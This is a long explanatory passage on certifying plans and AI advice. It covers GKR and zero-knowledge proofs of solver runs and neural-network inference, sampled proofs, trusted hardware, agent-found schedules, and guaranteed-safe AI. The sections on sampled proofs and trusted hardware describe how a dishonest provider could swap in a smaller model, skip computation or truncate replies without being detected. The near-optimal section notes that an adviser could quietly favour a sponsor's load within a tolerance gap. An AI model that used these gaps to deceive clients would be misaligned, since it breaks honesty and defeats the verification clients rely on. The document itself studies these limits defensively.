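The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, verifies a program written as layers of additions and multiplications. It turns a claim about the output into a claim about the layer before, and repeats this until the claim is about the input.

For example, a small program calculates the benefit of three medical kits and one food kit. Its first layer multiplies, giving 5 × 3 = 15 and 4 × 1 = 4, and its second layer adds the products to get 19. The verifier could easily do this sum, but the same steps work for layers with millions of operations. As in the sum-check examples, all calculations are modulo 1,009.

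1. The prover sends the line 15 − 11X, which equals the first product at X = 0 and the second at X = 1. The verifier confirms that 15 + 4 = 19 and picks a random number, 10, where the line equals −95. The claim about the output is now a claim about the products: the line through them has the value −95 at 10.
2. At 10, the line through any two products equals −9 times the first plus 10 times the second. The benefits per kit, 5 and 4, lie on the line 5 − Z, and the numbers of kits, 3 and 1, lie on 3 − 2Z. The factors −9 and 10 lie on 19Z − 9. So −95 should be the sum of (19Z − 9)(5 − Z)(3 − 2Z) over Z = 0 and Z = 1, which the sum-check protocol can verify. The prover sends the polynomial 38Z³ − 265Z² + 402Z − 135. Its values at 0 and 1 are −135 and 40, which add up to −95. The verifier picks another random number, 4, where the polynomial equals −335.
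3. The verifier works out the three factors at 4 from the wiring of the program and the inputs. They are 67, 1 and −5, and their product is −335, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who claimed a benefit of 20 would have to send a false line in the first step. Unless the prover got lucky with the random numbers, this would lead to a false claim about the products and then to one about the inputs, which the verifier can check because it knows the inputs.

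In a longer program, checking each layer leaves the verifier with claims about the previous layer at two random points. Sanjaya and colleagues explain that a random combination merges these claims into one before the next step. The verifier never calculates the layers in between. Numbering a million results takes about 20 binary digits per result, and each operation combines two results, so a layer of that size takes about 40 rounds of sum-check.

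At the end, the verifier needs the value of the input's polynomial at a random point. If the input is public, the verifier calculates this value. If the input is hidden, the prover proves the value with a polynomial commitment. In practice, the prover replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes of everything sent so far, which turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check.

### Proving the result instead of the solver's run

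An adviser could use these tools to prove that a solver ran correctly, but certifying an optimum this way takes a great deal of computation. *Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs* (Angel, Blumberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that a leading compiler needed over a million multiplications to represent solving a linear program with three variables and three equations.

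Several features of solvers make their runs hard to prove. The number of steps depends on the data, so the compiler has to allow for the largest number that might occur. A solver also looks up table entries at positions not known in advance, and each lookup needs its own evidence. Even multiplying two decimals can take hundreds of constraints.

An ordinary solver finds the plan and the dual multipliers, and the Otti system proves only that they pass the optimality check, not how they were found. This saves work because checking an answer can be easier to prove than calculating it. For example, calculating 30 divided by a hidden number is awkward in modular arithmetic, but if the prover supplies the quotient, the proof only has to show that the quotient times the hidden number is 30.

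Suppose all eight numbers in the truck example are secret: the benefit, weight and packing time of each kit, and the two limits. With the fractions scaled up to whole numbers, checking the plan and the multipliers takes 12 multiplications. The proof must also show that some numbers aren't negative, which is harder because modular arithmetic has no negative numbers. If a truck with a limit of 24 units carries 28, its spare capacity is −4, but modulo 1,009 this is the same as 1,005, so the truck appears to have room. To rule this out, the prover has to write the spare capacity with a few binary digits. Five digits can represent numbers only up to 31, so 1,005 would fail the check.

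Sixteen numbers need this treatment: the eight data values, the two quantities in the plan, the two multipliers and the four amounts of slack. With a larger prime and ten binary digits per number, the whole check takes 172 multiplications, including one for each digit.

On benchmarks for commercial solvers, Otti took between 0.1 and 19 seconds to produce a proof. For linear and semidefinite programs, producing the proof took on average 30 to 40 times as long as finding the solution. Some problems solved by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, have no exact certificate. For these, Otti uses a check with a small probability of error, and proofs took on average 80 times as long as solving.

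Such a proof shows that the plan is optimal for the committed data while keeping the data secret. Angel and colleagues suggest that a school could prove that its admissions were optimal under secret criteria. They also suggest that a hospital could show a prospective kidney donor that donating would get their partner a compatible organ, without revealing the list of donors.

However, the client can't check data it can't see. A hospital that left some donors off its list could still prove that its matches were optimal for the list it committed to. Someone independent therefore has to compare the data with the original records and recalculate the commitment.

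### Proving what a neural network computed

A neural network's answer usually has no certificate, but the provider can instead prove that the network produced it. Researchers call this zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML. The provider commits to the model's weights once, and each proof shows that the committed weights, applied to the client's input, give the stated output.

Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which these proofs can't handle directly. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describes the usual remedy, fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole number multiplied by a scale. With a scale of one hundredth, 0.37 × 1.25 becomes 37 × 125. The result is 4,625 ten-thousandths, which rounds down to 46 hundredths. The prover also supplies the remainder, 25, and the proof shows that 4,625 = 46 × 100 + 25 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 99.

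Some steps, such as taking an exponential, aren't simple additions and multiplications. For these, the prover and verifier use a public table of inputs and outputs, and the proof shows that every pair the prover used is in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries, which are about 0.00024 apart for inputs from −8 to 8. In tests on small language models, the tables had no measurable effect on how well the models predicted text.

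The proof must also rule out totals that exceed the prime, because a prover could otherwise change a result by a multiple of the prime undetected. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2^31, and a single step of a large model can add 2^15 products and reach a total of 2^29. The system therefore needs a proved limit on every intermediate number.

The integer version is a slightly different model from the original. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with about 32 billion parameters, agreed with the original on the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) in 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The provider also has to use the integer version to answer clients. With ordinary floating-point software, a tiny rounding difference could change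 one token and everything after it, leaving even an honest provider unable to prove its answer.

### What the proofs cost in 2026

Sanjaya and colleagues measured an existing system, zkGPT, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Computing 64 tokens took 0.095 seconds, and proving the computation took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Using more than 16 processor threads didn't help, because the prover was waiting for data from memory.

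Their own system, zkComposer, divides the model into parts, with a commitment to the values at each boundary. Neighbouring parts share that commitment, so a prover can't change the values between them. Computers can prove all the parts at the same time, which reduced proving time by up to 6.84 times. Proving the parts one after another reduced the memory needed by up to 8.1 times.

Newer systems on graphics processors (GPUs) do much better. On one GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove Qwen2.5-32B's computation of 4,096 tokens, at a cost of about 6 cents. Across Solberg's tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

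The largest model whose computation has been fully proved appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, the system that proved it. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, and proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The only earlier system to prove this model needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

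FlashProve reaches this speed by working on 24 requests of 1,024 tokens at once, so a batch takes nearly four minutes. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but the provider does this only once for about 16 million requests.

The table includes an older system, zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Weights hidden |
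|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve (Pogorelec) | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | 17 s | Yes |

The two newest systems, Sable and FlashProve, prove different things. Solberg explains that a Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choices between likely tokens and the rule for when to stop. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the most likely next token after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard, but a provider could still cut the reply short without the client detecting it. Solberg's paper presents a competing system, but these differences matter to a client who wants to know that a whole reply is genuine.

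Memory may limit the size of provable models before speed does. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that memory capacity limits what a system can prove before data movement limits how fast it can prove it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) develops a provable form of DeepSeek-V3, a larger model than Llama 4 Maverick, but proving a complete run is a further step.

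#### Proving only a sample

A provider can save work by committing to all the intermediate values and then proving only a few randomly chosen parts. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) did this with Llama-2-70B, using at most eight tokens. It divided the computation into 163 parts and proved five of them, two fixed and three random. Committing and proving took 1,259 seconds, and checking took 46.3 seconds.

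If a provider falsified half of the parts, checking three random samples would detect this about 87% of the time. The detection rate would fall to about 2% if the provider falsified a single part outside the two fixed ones. Sampling therefore works best against wholesale substitution, such as using a smaller model for the entire answer.

Song's FlashProve-Next also uses sampling, but checks the ordinary floating-point computation instead of an integer version, so the provider doesn't have to change the model it serves. Each sampled step must match a reference calculation within a limit on rounding errors. With the default settings, a provider could still skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and be accepted every time. Lowering this threshold from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the amount of proving work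 by about 6.6.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes an even faster method, which commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds. It is faster because it relies on assumptions about the models instead of cryptographic ones, so its guarantee is weaker.

### Running the model again, or trusting the hardware

An auditor who has the weights can rerun the model with about as much computation as the original answer took, instead of 40 or more times as much. This requires software that gives exactly the same result each time, or a test that tolerates small differences. Clients of closed models don't have the weights, so they would have to rely on someone who does.

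Trusted hardware is a processor that runs a program in a protected area and signs a certificate identifying the code. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) explains that the client can compare this certificate with the published code before sending a prompt. Only the checked code can read the prompt, whereas a provider that produces a zkML proof normally sees everything the client writes.

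In return, the client has to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract its secrets. Miller also describes a recent test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. A routing service then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs only on trusted hardware. Three providers are too few to judge the technology by, and a leaked prompt doesn't show that the wrong model answered.

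| Method | What the client relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model again | Access to the weights, or someone honest who has them; repeatable results | A second run |
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker, and correct published code | Special hardware |
| Full proof | Cryptography and a correct checking program | At best about 40 times the original computation |
| Sampled proof | As for a full proof; some cheating below a threshold goes unnoticed | Depends on the number of samples |

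### What an accepted proof establishes

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain what soundness means for proofs about a language model. Except with negligible probability, a dishonest prover can't use weights other than the committed ones, change the declared architecture, or claim a result that those weights don't produce on the stated input. An accepted proof therefore shows that the output is consistent with the committed weights, the declared architecture and the input.

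The proof doesn't show that the weights are good. Someone may have trained the model badly or planted a flaw in it, and Wang lists training and attacks on the model as outside the scope of NanoZK. The proof also doesn't show that the advice is sound. If a language model recommends two kits of each kind, a perfect proof would confirm that the model recommended that load, even though four medical kits would provide more benefit.

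As with other certificates, the proof is still valid if the input is false. Song likewise does not cover whether the information a model gets from outside tools, such as a web search, is true.

The client also needs to know which model a commitment stands for. If the weights are public, anyone can recalculate a commitment like Sable's. If they are secret, the commitment only shows that the provider used the same weights each time, so someone has to link those weights to evidence about the model's quality.

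In Liang and colleagues' proposal, the provider commits to the model's weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the provider can't tune the model to them. The provider then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. If later answers come with proofs for the same commitment, clients know they are getting the model the auditor tested.

The score still has the usual margin of sampling error, and large tests take a long time to prove. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens. At that rate, a test with a thousand such texts would take about 36 hours.

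Proof systems can also have bugs. The FlashProve team proved its protocol sound in Lean and wrote two checking programs, one in Lean as a reference. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so people still have to compare them by hand.

### If the cryptography fails

In the small GKR example, the verifier knew the inputs and picked each random number after seeing the prover's message. Under these conditions, the GKR protocol, like the interactive sum-check protocol, needs no cryptographic assumption.

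Hiding inputs and making proofs non-interactive both bring in such assumptions. A prover that could find two sets of weights with the same commitment could answer with either one. A prover that replaces the verifier's questions with hashes can also retry in private as often as it likes, so the soundness error has to be tiny. The 0.4% error in the first sum-check example would be far too high, since a cheating prover would succeed after about 250 attempts. Solberg calculates an error of 2^−103 for the interactive protocol behind Sable.

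The assumptions differ between systems. Sable relies on hash functions. NanoZK also relies on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, which a large quantum computer could compute efficiently. ZKTorch depends on a secret number that several parties generate together. Anyone who knew this number could forge proofs, but nobody can recover it if at least one party was honest.

Such assumptions sometimes fail. Researchers have found practical ways to create two files with the same hash under MD5 and SHA-1, both once widely used.

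A client who relies on succinct proofs should know which assumptions those proofs depend on and be able to switch to another proof system if one fails. Dual multipliers and proof logs don't depend on such assumptions, because checking them takes only arithmetic and logic.

### Choosing what to certify

The client should ask for a certificate of the result if one exists. Multipliers or a proof log show that a load is optimal, whether the adviser found it with a solver, a language model or a guess. A proof that a solver ran as written takes more work to produce and establishes less, since the solver may have a bug. Likewise, if an algorithm has an approximation ratio and the adviser can supply a bound for the case at hand, the client should ask for that bound rather than a proof that the algorithm ran.

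If the data must stay secret, the adviser can prove in zero knowledge that the certificate passes its check, as Otti does. The client still gets a guarantee about the result, but that guarantee now depends on cryptography and on whoever inspected the data.

A proof of the procedure makes sense when no certificate for the result exists, as with a lottery, a forecast or an AI model's judgement of a design. It is also the right choice for the simulation with the client's seed if the client can't rerun the simulator. The proof would confirm that the agreed program produced the reported average, but the client would still have to allow for sampling error and differences between the simulator and the real world.

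## Judging AI advice on plans and designs

For some hard problems, AI agents now find better plans than specialised commercial software does. The evidence supplied with those plans ranges from a complete proof to a good test score.

In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) gave scheduling problems, most of them unsolved, to coding agents based on Anthropic's Claude models. The agents could use only open-source tools and code they wrote themselves. In the largest problem, a factory has to finish 100 jobs on 1,000 machines, a total of 100,000 operations, as early as possible. An agent-written solver found a schedule lasting 525,515 time units, beating the previous record of 533,080. No schedule can take less than 522,298, so the new one is at most about 0.6% longer than the shortest possible.

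The same solver, unchanged, improved the records for all ten problems in that family and solved two of them to optimality. With the same amount of computing, its schedules were at most 1.8% above the lower bound, while those of two leading commercial solvers were between 2.4% and 5.8% above it. A separate program checked every schedule.

Bounds also exposed errors in earlier research. In one group of scheduling problems, two robots carry jobs between machines, and the published bounds were based only on the trips with a load. Suppose ten jobs start at a loading station, every machine is 3 minutes away, and each job needs one 5-minute operation. The loaded trips take 30 minutes, or 15 per robot. But the robots also have to return empty at least eight times, which takes another 24 minutes. Together they travel for at least 54 minutes, so one of them makes its last delivery at 27 minutes or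 later. That job takes another 5 minutes, so no schedule can finish in under 32 minutes.

Albrecht and colleagues used such bounds to show that eleven published finishing times are impossible for the problem files that researchers share. They also proved that eight published schedules are optimal, including two that nobody had proved optimal before. So a bound can refute a claim about a plan's value even if nobody has published the plan.

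### Records, proofs and test scores

Many AI results provide a good plan without proving that no better one exists. AutoMIP, the agent system in *Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (2026), found new best-known plans for 31 of 60 open MIPLIB problems. Bai and colleagues cite a project by Huang and co-authors, *How much can LLMs help solve MIPs?* (2026), that resolved 52 of 217 open MIPLIB problems, but they don't say how many of those results were proofs of optimality.

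Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, prompted a single agent to discover and prove the best possible lower and upper bounds. Each problem took about 30 minutes on average. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026), the agent proved optimality for three open MIPLIB problems in 11 to 34 minutes. For one of them, conventional software had found a plan in 2019 after 11 hours, and the agent proved in 20 minutes that no plan is better.

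The agent's arguments combined tree searches, custom proofs and open-source software for linear programs. A client who wants to rely on such an argument should ask the agent to write it as a proof log, which it can probably do if it can devise the proof. Failing that, the client should at least have the bounds recalculated with safe rounding.

AI agents also write parts of solvers. Xu, Zhou and Pokutta (2026), in *Agentic MIP Research*, had agents write plug-ins for SCIP that narrow the range of each decision during the search. The plug-ins solved five more problems in a MIPLIB benchmark set, compared with two more from SCIP's upgrade from version 9 to version 10. But a faulty plug-in, like a faulty presolve step, could rule out the best plan and produce a false bound.

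To prevent this, Xu and colleagues test each plug-in on small artificial problems by listing all the feasible plans and checking that the plug-in doesn't rule out any of them. These tests catch many mistakes, but they don't cover the client's own problem. A proof log would cover it if the plug-in writes its steps to the log.

Test scores are often the only evidence for an algorithm that makes repeated decisions. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) asked language models for algorithms that manage stock, direct queues and choose which products to offer. GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the best existing method on almost all the test problems, even when it had to write the algorithm before seeing them. Scores from algorithms written beforehand are good evidence for similar problems, because nobody could fit those algorithms to the tests. But the best existing method's score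 isn't a bound on the best possible score unless someone has proved that method optimal.

The usual evidence for a physical design is a working example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. A working device shows that the design meets its requirements under the test conditions. Showing that no smaller or cheaper device could meet the same requirements takes a bound from physics, like those for optical devices.

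### Certified circuits and action plans

Some of the most thoroughly certified designs are small circuits made of XOR gates, which output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1. *The Refutation Gap* describes 121 circuits with certified minimum sizes. For 111 of them, a separate program checked a solver's proof that one gate fewer is impossible. For the other ten, a simple counting argument was enough. The median proof was 1.1 megabytes, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. The largest was 301 megabytes and took 440 seconds to check.

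Circuits for real ciphers are much larger. The most studied one performs a step called MixColumns in AES, a widely used encryption standard. Since 2001 the smallest published circuit for this step has shrunk from 108 gates to 88, and OpenAI models helped find the latest. The only known lower bound is 32, because the step has 32 different outputs and each needs its own gate. The 88-gate circuit could therefore be anywhere from optimal to 2.75 times as large as necessary. Engineers can use it either way, but they can't tell whether it's worth looking for an 80-gate circuit.

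Dold and colleagues developed certificates for plans that consist of a sequence of actions. Suppose a driver has to get from a depot to a clinic. The road from the depot to a village costs 3, the road from the village to the clinic costs 2, and the direct road costs 6. To prove that no route costs less than 5, the adviser supplies a rule: the cost so far is at least 0 at the depot, 3 at the village and 5 at the clinic. The verifier checks three things:

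- the rule holds at the start, where the cost is 0
- no road breaks the rule (for example, a cost of at least 3 at the village becomes at least 5 at the clinic)
- the rule excludes reaching the clinic for less than 5.

Real planning problems have too many situations to list, so the certificate expresses the rule as formulas and proves the three statements in steps that VeriPB can check. Dold and colleagues show how A*, a standard search algorithm, can produce these certificates with modest extra work.

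### The choice that a gap leaves open

In the truck example, four medical kits have a benefit of 20, while three medical kits and one food kit have a benefit of 19. Both loads are within 5% of the best, but the first includes no food. A client who asks for any load within 5% of the best lets the adviser decide whether to include food. An adviser who prefers one of the loads, perhaps because a sponsor makes medical kits, can recommend it without making a false claim.

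Electricity markets have the same problem on a large scale. Suppose either of two power stations could supply the last 100 megawatt-hours, one at a cost of $5,000 and the other at $5,010, and the market price is $60 per megawatt-hour. The station that runs receives $6,000 and makes a profit of about $1,000, while the other makes nothing. If the whole system costs $1 million a day, choosing the more expensive station raises the total by 0.001%, a tenth of the gap at which solvers commonly stop. Johnson, Oren and Svoboda showed in 1997 that schedules with almost the same total cost could give individual stations very different profits.

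Neumann and Brown found similar freedom in a 2021 study of a fully renewable European electricity system. Allowing the cost to rise just 0.5% above the minimum permitted a wide range of investments. But even when the cost could rise 10%, the system needed wind power on land or at sea, some hydrogen storage, and a stronger transmission network.

Statements about every near-optimal plan can be more useful to a client than a single optimum, and they can also be certified. One of the cutting planes for the truck was x + y ≤ 4. The benefit, 5x + 4y, equals 5(x + y) − y, so it is at most 20 − y. Any load with a benefit of at least 19 therefore contains at most one food kit, so it needs at least three medical kits. The organisation can order three medical kits now, whichever of these loads the client prefers.

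If the client has a second preference, the simplest remedy is to state it as a tie-breaking rule before the adviser starts. For the truck, the rule could be to send as many food kits as possible while staying within 5% of the best benefit. The same inequality proves that three medical kits and one food kit is the right answer under this rule.

A smaller gap also narrows the choice. With a tolerance of 1%, only the four medical kits remain, so a client who wanted food has no suitable option. Shrinking the gap also can't break exact ties. If a plan involves 20 separate choices between two equally good suppliers, more than a million plans have the same value. When the tied options affect different people, a lottery with a random seed that the adviser doesn't control may be the fairest way to choose.

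A client who doesn't know what to prefer can ask for several plans that differ as much as possible. One method is to set a limit on total cost, then find the smallest and largest possible amount of each thing the client cares about. Finding each minimum or maximum is an ordinary optimisation problem, so the adviser can supply a bound for it.

### Certifying a set of trade-offs

Suppose the client cares about both the total benefit and the number of food kits, but can't say how much benefit an extra food kit is worth. The adviser can then list every Pareto-optimal combination, meaning one where improving either quantity would reduce the other. The truck has four:

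| Food kits | Medical kits | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 |

Two inequalities prove that this list is complete. The benefit is at most 20 − y, which covers loads with up to two food kits. The packing time limits medical kits to 6 − 2y, so the benefit is at most 5(6 − 2y) + 4y = 30 − 6y. With three food kits, this second bound is 12, and there is no time to pack a fourth. The table shows that each of the first two food kits lowers the maximum benefit by 1 unit and the third lowers it by 6. Knowing this would probably help the client more than any single recommendation.

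In *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability*, Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2025) produce certificates like this for problems with yes-or-no decisions. Whenever the solver finds a plan, it adds a constraint that excludes that plan and every plan that is no better on any objective. Once no plan remains, the list is complete, and a VeriPB proof shows that the solver missed no combination. Logging the proof increased solving time by 14% to 29% on average, depending on the method.

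VeriPB doesn't directly support multiple objectives at once, so the proof has to define at the start how plans compare and keep that definition throughout. VeriPB doesn't check that the proof does this, but Jabs and colleagues point out that a simple search of the proof file is enough to confirm it.

Combining the objectives into a weighted total and trying different weights can miss good compromises. In an example from the same paper, the aim is to minimise two costs, and the three Pareto-optimal combinations are (4, 8), (5, 6) and (6, 3). The average of the first and last is (5, 5.5), which is better than (5, 6). So for any weights, either the first or the last has a lower total than (5, 6), and an adviser who relies on weights will never recommend that compromise.

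### Combining guarantees

A recommendation often depends on several kinds of evidence. Suppose an adviser recommends a delivery plan for the coming year, and the client has the following:

1. Model: the client has tested the model and saved a copy. The adviser solved a rewritten version, and a checker confirmed that the rewrite preserves any certified gap.
2. Plan: under the forecast, the plan's expected cost is 100 a day, and a proof shows that no plan costs less than 98.
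3. Forecast: with 97% confidence, the forecast cost of every plan is within 3 of its true cost.
4. Trial: with 98% confidence, fresh trials show that the plan's true cost is at most 101.

Without the trial, the plan could actually cost 103 while another plan costs 95, so the client knows only that the plan costs at most 8 more than the best one. The forecast error counts twice because it can make the recommended plan look too cheap and the best plan look too expensive. The trial replaces 103 with 101, which reduces the possible difference to 6.

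The forecast bound fails with probability at most 3% and the trial bound with probability at most 2%, so the combined claim has at least 95% confidence. This holds even if the two failures share a cause. Assuming they were independent would only lower the maximum combined risk from 5% to 4.94%.

When an adviser narrows the options in stages, the stages' approximation ratios multiply instead of adding. If its shortlist includes an option within 10% of the minimum cost, and it then finds a plan within 5% of the cheapest on the shortlist, that plan costs at most 1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155 times the minimum.

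All these figures assume that the coming year resembles the one in the forecast. If the client believes there is a 20% chance that a strike or a closed road will make the forecast useless, the total risk rises to as much as 25%. Raising the forecast's confidence from 97% to 99.9% would reduce the total risk only to 22.1%. The client would do better to ask how the plan performs during a strike. Because the 20% is a judgement, the total is no longer a statistical confidence level, and a report should list the statistical and judged risks separately.

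Risks also accumulate across decisions. A client who accepts 40 recommendations a year, each with 95% confidence, should expect up to two of them, on average, to be based on a false claim.

### How far guarantees can extend

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI systems in general. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as a limit on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) based its Safeguarded AI research programme on the same idea.

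Proponents argue that a proof covers every situation in the model, whereas tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. People can also inspect a model and a specification even if they can't follow how the AI system reached its answer. Writing formal proofs used to take an enormous amount of expert work, but the amount needed is falling quickly. Anthropic reports that its latest models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

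Critics reply that a proof covers only the model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that for many of the threats people worry about, nobody has an accurate enough model of the world or enough data about its current state. Faster theorem proving doesn't supply either.

The usual answer is that a model can be cautious instead of exact, as an uncertainty set is, and that a monitor can switch to a simple backup plan when events no longer fit the model. This works if the cautious model still permits a useful plan. If the client knows only that a medical kit weighs at most 25 units, no load that includes one can be guaranteed, and the best certified load is three food kits, with a benefit of 12. Engineers can often accept wide margins for a bridge or a warehouse. But for a new tax or a school reform, a model that included everything people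 might do would probably rule out almost nothing, so I-know-it-works guarantees are not a realistic goal for such policies.

The specification can also be wrong. The project behind *The Refutation Gap* built the matrices for one cipher with the wrong structure. Its internal checks compared each circuit with the faulty matrix, so they couldn't reveal the mistake. The project found it only because its circuit had 134 gates and the published one had 121. Proponents can fairly answer that a specification is much shorter than the system it governs, so more people can review it. But the example suggests that someone should also compare the results with an outside source.

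Even a perfect model and specification don't guarantee that a recommendation can be proved optimal. The AES circuit has no uncertain data, yet its minimum size could be anywhere from 32 to 88 gates. Safety claims are often easier to prove because they rarely require the design to be the best one. Lean took a median of 5.8 seconds to check that a circuit of about 100 gates computes the right function.

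Dickson's objection seems to rule out a single guarantee for broad policy advice, but a client can still certify parts of that advice. In a vaccination campaign, for example, an adviser could prove that the delivery routes cost at most 2% more than the cheapest ones and that the budget is sufficient for every vaccine price in a stated range. A trial would be needed to find out whether people will come to be vaccinated.

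### What to demand before accepting "this is the best plan"

For any kind of advice, a client can start with the same requests:

1. Get the model in plain words, and compare it with the original request.
2. Recalculate the plan's value and test every limit using your own copy of the data.
3. Ask for a bound and find out who or what checked it. If there isn't one, "best" means only "best found so far".
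4. Ask what other plans lie within the gap and who would gain or lose under each.
5. Ask for a list of assumptions, with the evidence for each and the events that would make it false.

The remaining questions depend on the type of advice:

| Advice | What else to demand | What usually remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | A lower bound on the finishing time or cost; a test with longer task times; a tie-breaking rule fixed in advance | Real task times, and whether people consider the schedule fair |
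| Budget | Multipliers that show what an extra dollar would achieve; a certified list of trade-offs; a plan that works for a stated range of prices | Whether the benefit scores reflect what the client values |
| Engineering design | Tests of a physical prototype; allowance for manufacturing errors; a physical bound if the claim is that no design is better | Conditions outside the tests, and requirements that nobody wrote down |
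| Policy | A trial with its size and measures of success fixed in advance; certificates for the parts that are calculations, such as costs; the alternatives that the adviser rejected | How people will respond, and which outcomes matter most |
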